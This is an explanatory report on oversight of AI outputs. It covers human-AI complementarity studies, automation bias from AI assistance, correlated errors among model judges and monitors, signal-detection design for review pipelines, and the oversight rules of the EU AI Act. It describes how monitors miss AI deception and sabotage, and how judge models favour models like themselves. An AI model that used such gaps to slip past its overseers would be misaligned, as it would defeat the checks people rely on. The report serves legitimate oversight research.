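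Selection raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about four questions, to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect selector would have reached only about 78%.

The selector found few of those questions because the model had low confidence on hard questions, which people also found hard. On the 122 test questions where the model was least sure, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. But in the fact-checking study, people outscored the model by 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was uninformative, with an AUC of about 0.5.

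Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on the uncertain questions rose to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People ended up almost exactly as accurate as the model, mainly because they adopted its correct answers.

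In another method, the model split each question into subtasks, and people handled those it was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions and long documents but not with the deception tasks. On those, the model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and created no subtask to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Opportunity and risk

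The largest of the three studies is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some ask whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message is deceptive or which of two replies a user preferred. Others test facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning and fairness. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. In total, 416 people made 35,613 judgements. The researchers compared the most common of the three human answers with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

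The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. The risk, R, is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. The table shows both for unaided people and Sonnet.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect selector would add the whole opportunity (Ω), the share of questions that only people got right, to Sonnet's accuracy and reach 78.0%. Its gain over the better single source is always the smaller of Ω and the risk (R), the share that only Sonnet got right. A real selector improves on Sonnet only if it chooses the human answer on more opportunity questions than risk questions.

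Correlated errors reduce both quantities by the same amount. If people and Sonnet had erred independently, the opportunity would have been 62.5% of Sonnet's 34.7% error rate, or 21.7%. It was actually nine percentage points lower, which corresponds to an error correlation (φ) of 0.39.

Part of the opportunity that Shi and colleagues call considerable is probably luck. If every question had two possible answers and a coin toss replaced the people, the coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. The opportunity would then be 17.4%, which is higher than with real people, but no selector could use it, because nothing distinguishes the questions on which the coin happens to be right. A selector can use an opportunity only if an observable feature of the case predicts where people do better.

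Different thresholds explain another part. On one group of robot tasks, people and Sonnet disagreed 66 times. In 63 of these cases, people refused the task and Sonnet accepted it, and 48 of those 63 tasks were unsafe. On a set of AI-written reports, Sonnet was stricter than people. It alone called the report deceptive in 35 of 37 disagreements, and 31 of those 35 reports were honest. Two reviewers with similar evidence but different thresholds would disagree in this one-sided way. Making Sonnet refuse more robot tasks and call fewer reports deceptive might therefore provide much of the benefit without any people. Gemini's disagreements with people about the robot tasks were more balanced, with 34 in one direction and 21 in the other, so Gemini and people probably responded to different evidence.

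### Help that makes people err like the model

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In Top-N assistance, people saw up to three of Sonnet's most likely answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from following its first choice. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the others for the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

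The table compares people with the model that helped them. Where the paper does not report values for the last three columns, they are derived from its published percentages.

| Model and help | People's accuracy | People right when the model is wrong | Opportunity | Perfect selector | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 78.0% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet, Top-N | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 72.4% | 0.62 |
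| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 76.6% | 0.41 |
| Gemini, subtask delegation | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 71.4% | 0.68 |

People's overall accuracy barely changed, but their errors became much more like the model's. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtask delegation. These gains hid the loss of about two fifths of the corrections people would otherwise have made.

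A signal detection analysis with the model's errors as the signal suggests that the two methods affected people differently, though the analysis is exact only for questions with two possible answers. With subtask delegation, c rose from 0.56 to 1.01 while d′ stayed at about 0.4, so people mainly became less willing to depart from the model's answer. With Top-N, c rose from 0.53 to 0.90 and d′ fell from 0.38 to 0.16, so people departed from the model's answer less often and were also worse at choosing when to do so.

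Whether this matters depends on the person's role. Subtask delegation raised accuracy by two points, which is useful if the person's answer is final. But if the person is there to catch the model's errors, both Top-N and subtask delegation made them worse at it. On detailed unsafe robot plans, for example, people answered correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation.

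Hiding the model's ranking did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also displayed, people who chose one of the displayed answers picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time when choosing between two replies. Random choice would have been right about half the time. Unaided groups were right on only about 28% and 36% of Sonnet's errors in these datasets, so people already tended to make the same mistakes, and the rationales seem to have strengthened that tendency. On one deception question, all three unaided people answered correctly, while the three who saw the rationales all answered incorrectly and with less confidence.

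Subtask delegation was meant to give people the parts that were hard for the model. On the cultural questions, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing finished work.

These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate online study and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Still, the fall in corrections was large, appeared with both methods and fits what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people an AI's reasoning and verdict.

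Another weakness of the Top-N result is that the assistant could not search the web. On a set of factual questions that needed searching, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points. Without that dataset, Top-N would have raised overall accuracy by about one point. The dataset accounts for at most about four of the 16 points by which corrections fell, because it contains few of Sonnet's errors.

Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. People and both models were right less than half the time on the test set's yes-or-no deception questions about an AI's messages. Random mistakes would not produce this, so either everyone shared a bias or some of the labels are wrong. For the choice between replies, the "right" answer was the preference of the original user, who had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the raters had not.

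### Why selection found so little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of a dataset, a confidence signal, a calibration method and a pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they used the selection rule that did best on the test questions. Even with this advantage, selection averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation would not know in advance whether people or the model were better on each dataset. One simple rule compared the three unaided people with five runs of Sonnet and took the answer of whichever group agreed more among themselves. It was right on 67.9% of all 3,163 test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

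Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.87. If a selector could separate opportunity from risk that well, the best threshold would add about 3.4 points. The actual gain was 0.9 points, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.35. A likely reason is that questions on which a model's confidence is low tend to be hard for people too, which also limited Xu and colleagues' selector.

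The model's confident errors were another obstacle. On unsafe robot tasks, all five runs of Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in 39 cases that people got right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer each time. Shi and colleagues compared this rule with two versions of a selector that read the question and decided who should answer it. Across the robot tasks and two deception datasets, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three methods, compared with only 3% to 4% in the other five datasets.

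The selector that read the questions used rules drawn from Xu and colleagues' data. In that study, people seemed better at noticing social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. The selector was no more accurate than the model alone, which is a reason to be wary of dividing oversight between people and AI based on general impressions of their strengths.

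Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which models perform poorly. They required a screening model to be right less than 70% of the time, and rejected several monitoring tasks because models already did them almost perfectly. An opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate, so if a model is right 95% of the time, people could correct at most 5% of its answers. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also weaker than the best models of December 2026. The 12.7% is therefore probably higher than an organisation would find with a current model on ordinary work.

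### Could a second AI replace the person?

If people are slow and help makes their errors more like the model's, a second model might do the same job more cheaply. In Shi and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and at 0.41 between unaided people and a model. A perfect selector would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% with people and one model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall.

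Some of this advantage may be noise, since careless mistakes also lower a correlation, as the coin toss shows. The advantage also applies only to unaided people. When people had Top-N help, their errors had a correlation of 0.62 with Sonnet's, so their errors were no more independent of Sonnet's than Gemini's were.

Larger studies of language models confirm that they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

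Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure they call CAPA:

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, κₚ is about 0.28.

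Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that κₚ rose with capability. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, which makes such judges lenient towards errors they would make themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

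*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) questions what CAPA measures, noting that its chance term assumes wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two models can choose it without having anything else in common, and CAPA will count them as similar. This matters less for oversight than for explaining why models fail together, because an error that two models share goes uncaught whatever the cause. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice questions.

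The newest models tested also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation among frontier models was almost unchanged after adjusting for how hard each pair was, as judged by weaker models. Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models.

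Adding more models to a panel of judges helps little when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula for averaging correlated votes, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). On three datasets, the panel's majority vote was 0.2 points better, 6.5 points worse and 2.5 points worse than the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

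*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would do slightly better, with at least one of them right about 98.7% of the time. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

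### Choosing a different model

A common remedy is to take the second model from another company or family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it by having 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims. They looked for false agreement, where both models accept a false claim and nobody raises an objection. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

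p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models from different families lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose slightly. The first term of the formula explains these results, because a model from a different family may be less correlated with the first model but also less accurate, and error rates often matter more than a modest change in φ.

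The formula can also estimate the benefit of a large drop in correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models. The small models were right about 66% of the time. The table applies the formula to a frontier judge with an 8% error rate, paired with each of two possible partners.

| Second judge | Error rate | φ with the first | Both wrong | Judges disagree | First judge's errors exposed |
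|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 34.8% | 4.4% |

The weak model exposes more of the frontier model's errors than the other frontier model does, even though it is wrong four times as often. But it also creates about 25 more disputes for each extra error it exposes, and someone has to settle them. The frontier model was right in nearly nine out of ten of its disputes with the weak model.

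## Measuring error profiles and choosing a review design

An organisation's choice between adding a human reviewer, a second model or neither depends on the errors its own reviewers make on its own cases. It can measure these errors with a test and some arithmetic, and the results are also relevant to the human oversight that European law will soon require.

### Collecting the judgements

The test needs cases whose true status is known from a source other than the reviewers, such as outside experts. Each reviewer judges every case without seeing the other's answer. Human reviewers should also have no access to any other AI. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person who pastes the task into an AI and sends back its reply can score as well as a skilled user, and the score then measures the AI.

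Reviewers should give a reason for each flag so that evaluators can tell real hits from lucky ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, a study of AI models that check other models' recommendations. In 98% of catches, the overseer named the actual fault.

Suppose a company tests an AI reviewer and a human reviewer on the same 100 harmful and 400 harmless outputs. For the harmful and harmless outputs separately, it counts how many were judged correctly by both reviewers, only the AI, only the human, or neither.

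| | Both flag | Only the AI flags | Only the human flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 76 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Harmless | 16 | 26 | 56 | 302 |

The company can compare the simple rules using the counts alone. The either-flags rule would have missed 5 harmful outputs and flagged 98 harmless ones, while the both-flag rule would have missed 24 harmful outputs and flagged 16 harmless ones. The company needs d′ and c only to predict results at other thresholds. The AI's d′ is about 2.5 (95% interval 2.1 to 2.8) and the human's is about 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1), with c close to zero for both.

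If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, the error correlation among harmful cases is

φ = (share missed by both − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

This gives (0.05 − 0.11 × 0.18) / 0.12, or 0.25, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.43. The same formula with false-alarm rates gives 0.18 for the harmless cases. A single φ for all 500 cases could mislead, because two lenient reviewers err mostly on harmless cases, so their errors would look correlated even if they were independent within each kind of case.

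The company should then repeat the count for each type of case. Suppose two reviewers each miss 2% of blatant cases and 30% of subtle ones, and err independently within each type. If half the harmful cases are subtle, φ across all harmful cases is 0.15. Almost all the cases that both reviewers miss are subtle, so a third reviewer would help most with those.

### Perfect scores and rare joint misses

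A reviewer who catches every harmful case in a small test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of harmful cases:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful cases + 1)

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. It is best to correct every rate, not just the extreme ones, so that reviewers can be compared fairly. The next table shows the correction for a reviewer who flags 4 of 80 harmless outputs and catches all the harmful ones.

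| Harmful cases in the test | Corrected hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.7% | 2.98 | +0.11 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 3.57 | −0.19 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 4.40 | −0.61 |

The reviewer's record is flawless in all three rows, so the values differ only because the tests differ in size. Corrected values are therefore comparable only between reviewers who judged similar numbers of cases. A better solution is to include cases hard enough that no reviewer catches them all.

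Joint misses are harder to measure because they are rare. In the company's test, 5 joint misses in 100 harmful cases are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11.3%. If a test of n harmful cases has no joint misses, the upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the same formula to estimate the highest rate at which an AI could pass a test item alone, and its figures apply here too. Five cases without a joint miss show only that the rate is below 45%. It takes 29 such cases to show that the rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

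If the true rate is about 2%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 730 harmful cases. At a base rate of 2%, the company would have to review more than 36,000 ordinary outputs to find that many. It will probably have to add harmful cases to the test, or plant them in reviewers' normal work.

### Planted cases and the base rate

Regulators have proposed two ways of planting errors. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests in its guide to human oversight that systems include a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. For example, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) instead praises a technique from live X-ray screening, in which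 software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

Both approaches change how common bad cases are, and so may change the reviewer's threshold. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 normally sees 200 harmful outputs in 10,000, and the company plants another 200. A reviewer who adapted fully would lower the threshold, c, by about 0.39, which would raise the hit rate from 82% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 18% to 30%. The company would record the higher hit rate, but it would fall back to 82% once the planting stopped. In a test where half the cases were harmful, full adaptation would lower c by about 2.2. People adapt less than this, but experienced radiologists missed far fewer cancers when half the cases had one.

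The rarity of harmful outputs seems to affect d′ much less than c, so the company can estimate d′ from a test with many harmful cases and c from how often the reviewer flags real outputs. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 flags 9.2% of a stream in which 2% of outputs are harmful, c must be about 0.5 and the hit rate about 66%, even if both were different in the test.

Planted cases must also resemble real ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that an AI told to state a falsehood refused all five times and sometimes revealed the plant by explaining why. The paper now uses code to insert errors after the AI has replied, choosing types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support. It also includes true but surprising statements, because without them a reviewer could do well by objecting to anything odd.

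### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose the company has 10,000 outputs to review, of which 200 are harmful. Its AI reviewer has a d′ of 2.5, its human reviewer has a d′ of 1.8, and their errors are independent. A miss costs 50 units and a false alarm costs 1. The best β\* for either reviewer alone is then 49/50, so a neutral criterion is almost exactly right. The total cost in the table uses these values and leaves out the cost of the human's time.

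| Design, neutral thresholds | Misses | False alarms | Human readings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 21 | 1,035 | 0 | 2,092 |
| Human alone | 37 | 1,804 | 10,000 | 3,644 |
| Either-flags | 4 | 2,649 | 10,000 | 2,843 |
| Both-flag | 54 | 191 | 10,000 | 2,893 |
| Human reviews only the AI's flags | 54 | 191 | 1,214 | 2,893 |

Every design that involves the human costs more than using the AI alone. The last two designs reach the same decisions, so reading the other 8,786 outputs provides only data.

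The combinations do badly because thresholds that suit a reviewer working alone don't suit a pair. When the human sees only flagged outputs, 15% of what they see is harmful instead of 2%, so they should flag much more readily. The next table gives the results with better thresholds and adds two designs. In one, the human sees the AI's answer on every output, and in the other, a second person, as good as the first, settles disagreements.

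| Design | AI's c | Human's c | Misses | False alarms | Human readings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews only the AI's flags | 0 | −1.20 | 24 | 639 | 1,214 | 1,856 |
| The same, with a more lenient AI | −0.24 | −1.00 | 19 | 831 | 1,724 | 1,775 |
| Either-flags | +0.23 | +0.99 | 16 | 949 | 10,000 | 1,773 |
| AI advises on every output | 0 | −1.20 after a flag, +1.18 otherwise | 16 | 805 | 10,000 | 1,609 |
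| Second person settles disputes | 0 | 0 | 13 | 643 | 12,508 | 1,299 |

All of these designs do better than the AI alone. Reviewing only the flags of a lenient AI gives almost exactly the same total loss as the best either-flags pair, with about a sixth of the reading. Letting a second person settle disputes gives the lowest total loss, but it takes 2,508 more readings than having the AI advise on everything. The extra reading is worthwhile if a false alarm is worse than about eight additional readings.

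These totals assume that people find the right threshold. If the human with an AI adviser shifts their threshold only about half as far as they should, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants roughly did, the total is 1,982. The company would then be paying for 10,000 readings to improve on the AI by 5%.

### When errors overlap or a threshold moves

The plan might not work if the reviewers miss the same harmful outputs or if the human becomes stricter. The next table shows the effect of each change separately on the pair with neutral thresholds.

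| | Either-flags: misses | Either-flags: false alarms | Both-flag: misses | Both-flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 4 | 2,649 | 54 | 191 |
| φ among harmful outputs rises to 0.3 | 11 | 2,649 | 47 | 191 |
| Human's c rises to 0.5 | 7 | 1,743 | 83 | 84 |

When the two reviewers tend to miss the same harmful outputs, the either-flags rule misses 11 of the 200 instead of 4, but the both-flag rule does better. If the human flags less readily, both rules miss more harmful outputs. The total cost still falls from 2,843 to 2,107 under the either-flags rule, because the pair had been flagging too much, but it rises from 2,893 to 4,222 under the both-flag rule.

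The two changes also differ in how easy they are to detect. A stricter human flags fewer outputs, which is visible in the logs. A higher φ changes neither reviewer's hit rate nor false-alarm rate, so a company that appraises each reviewer separately would not notice it.

### Choosing the design

If the company can afford to have a person read every output, that person should record an answer before seeing the AI's. The EDPS suggests this where time allows, partly because it makes automation bias easier to detect. It also produces the joint counts needed to calculate φ. If the person reads only the outputs the AI flags, the company learns nothing about the AI's misses. Randomly sampling the outputs the AI passed would find few misses, because only 21 of those 8,786 outputs are harmful and a sample of 500 would contain about one. It is better to sample mostly from outputs the AI nearly flagged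 and to rely on planted cases for the rest.

Disputes should go to someone whose errors differ from those of both reviewers, ideally someone with more evidence. In the example, neutral thresholds produce 2,508 disputes, of which only 50 involve harmful outputs, so the arbiter faces the same 2% base rate as the reviewers. If arbiters see which side the AI took, the company should check whether they dismiss the AI's correct flags, as arbiters did in breast screening.

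Reviewers who know about each other will adjust their thresholds anyway, so the company should tell them which threshold to use. The threshold that is best for the pair can make a reviewer look poor in an individual appraisal. In the best pair under the either-flags rule, the human catches only 46% of harmful outputs. A manager who appraised that reviewer individually would demand more flags, which would make the pair perform worse.

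Overlapping misses are the drift that matters most for an either-flags pair, while for a person who checks the AI's flags, it is becoming too strict. The share of outputs that each reviewer flags is the easiest measure to monitor, because it needs no known answers. When the human's c rises from 0 to 0.5, that share falls from 20% to 9%, which would be obvious within a few hundred outputs. But a reviewer with a higher d′ would also flag less, as would anyone if harmful outputs became rarer, so a change in the share is a reason to run a test with known answers. The company should also run one whenever it changes the AI model. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, this work belongs to a "systemic" layer of oversight, separate from the people who check individual outputs.

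Changing what overseers see can matter as much as changing the model. Chen and colleagues had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The overseers could always see customer reviews that revealed the fault. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation, and whether a label on each customer review named the restaurant it described. They thought a longer account could make the overseers either more gullible or more suspicious. The overseers caught at least 99% of the faults throughout, but some rejected more of the good recommendations as the account grew longer. The most susceptible model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the customer reviews reduced the problem but did not remove it, and two Claude models were barely affected.

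Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion. That is plausible, but the errors were too easy to catch for the results to establish this. If the susceptible model's hit rate was 99% throughout, its calculated d′ fell from about 2.1 to 0.6 along with c. Harder errors would show whether the model had only become stricter or had also become worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Either way, a company that tracked only the share of errors caught would have missed the change.

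### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's rules on human oversight do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that these dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

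The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on those outputs, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

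Awareness of automation bias is a weak goal by the standards of signal detection theory. Like the instruction to stay sceptical that backfired in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, it does not directly improve d′. The wording also covers only one direction of error. An overseer who rejected every output would show no automation bias but would be useless. Frequent agreement with the AI does not prove that the bias exists, either. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed 95% of its recommendations. If the system were right 95% of the time, perfect overseers would also follow 95% of them. Measuring the bias requires comparing people's answers on the same cases with and without the AI's answer, and looking separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

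For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires that at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before anyone acts on it. If a wrong match is the bad case, this is the either-flags rule, because an objection from either person blocks the match. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong, and each checker has a d′ of 1.8 and a neutral criterion. One checker would let 18 wrong matches through and block 166 correct ones. Two independent checkers would let 3 wrong matches through and block 301 correct ones. If φ among the wrong matches were 0.3, two checkers would let 8 of them through.

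The benefit therefore depends on what "separately" means. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person review the first one's decision and having two people judge without knowing each other's answers. "Separately" suggests the second arrangement, but Article 14 does not explicitly forbid showing the second checker the first one's verdict. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two checkers to be the person operating the system. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and AESIA names border control as a common use of the technology.

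### What counts as evidence

Article 14 doesn't set a hit rate, a d′ or a maximum number of joint misses. The provider's technical file comes closest to requiring a measurement. Under the pre-Omnibus wording of the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must assess the oversight measures needed and include signed test reports and the metrics used to measure compliance with the other high-risk requirements. Article 14 is one of those requirements, so there is a good argument that providers should report how they tested oversight. But Annex IV doesn't name a metric or a pass mark.

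The provider also does not control much of what determines d′ and c. The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system, picks the overseers and must give them training, authority and support. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the provider still identifies the oversight measures, often without knowing how the system will be used, and that the Act does not oblige provider and deployer to cooperate before use begins. They argue that deployers should have to test the oversight tasks before assigning them to people. The monitoring that providers must do after sale could then draw on deployers' results, including figures for d′, c and φ.

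In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist asks whether overseers have been trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch. Experiments are expensive and their results may not apply to other settings, so Langer and colleagues suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

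A company could meet a checklist's requirements by training its reviewer, warning them about automation bias and letting them overrule the AI, yet still let more harm through by having them read only what the AI flags. In the 10,000-output example with neutral thresholds, adding this reviewer raises the number of harmful outputs that get through from 21 to 54. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the company's oversight makes things worse if the harm comes from misses. If the AI were flagging people for benefit fraud, the harm might come mainly from false alarms, which the same arrangement would cut from 1,035 to 191. In either case, the design would probably go against AESIA's guide, which usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, however many there are. But full review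 doesn't guarantee effective oversight either, since the human who read all 10,000 outputs barely improved on the AI. The most direct evidence of effectiveness would come from comparing both kinds of error with and without the overseer, on cases with known answers and at a realistic base rate.
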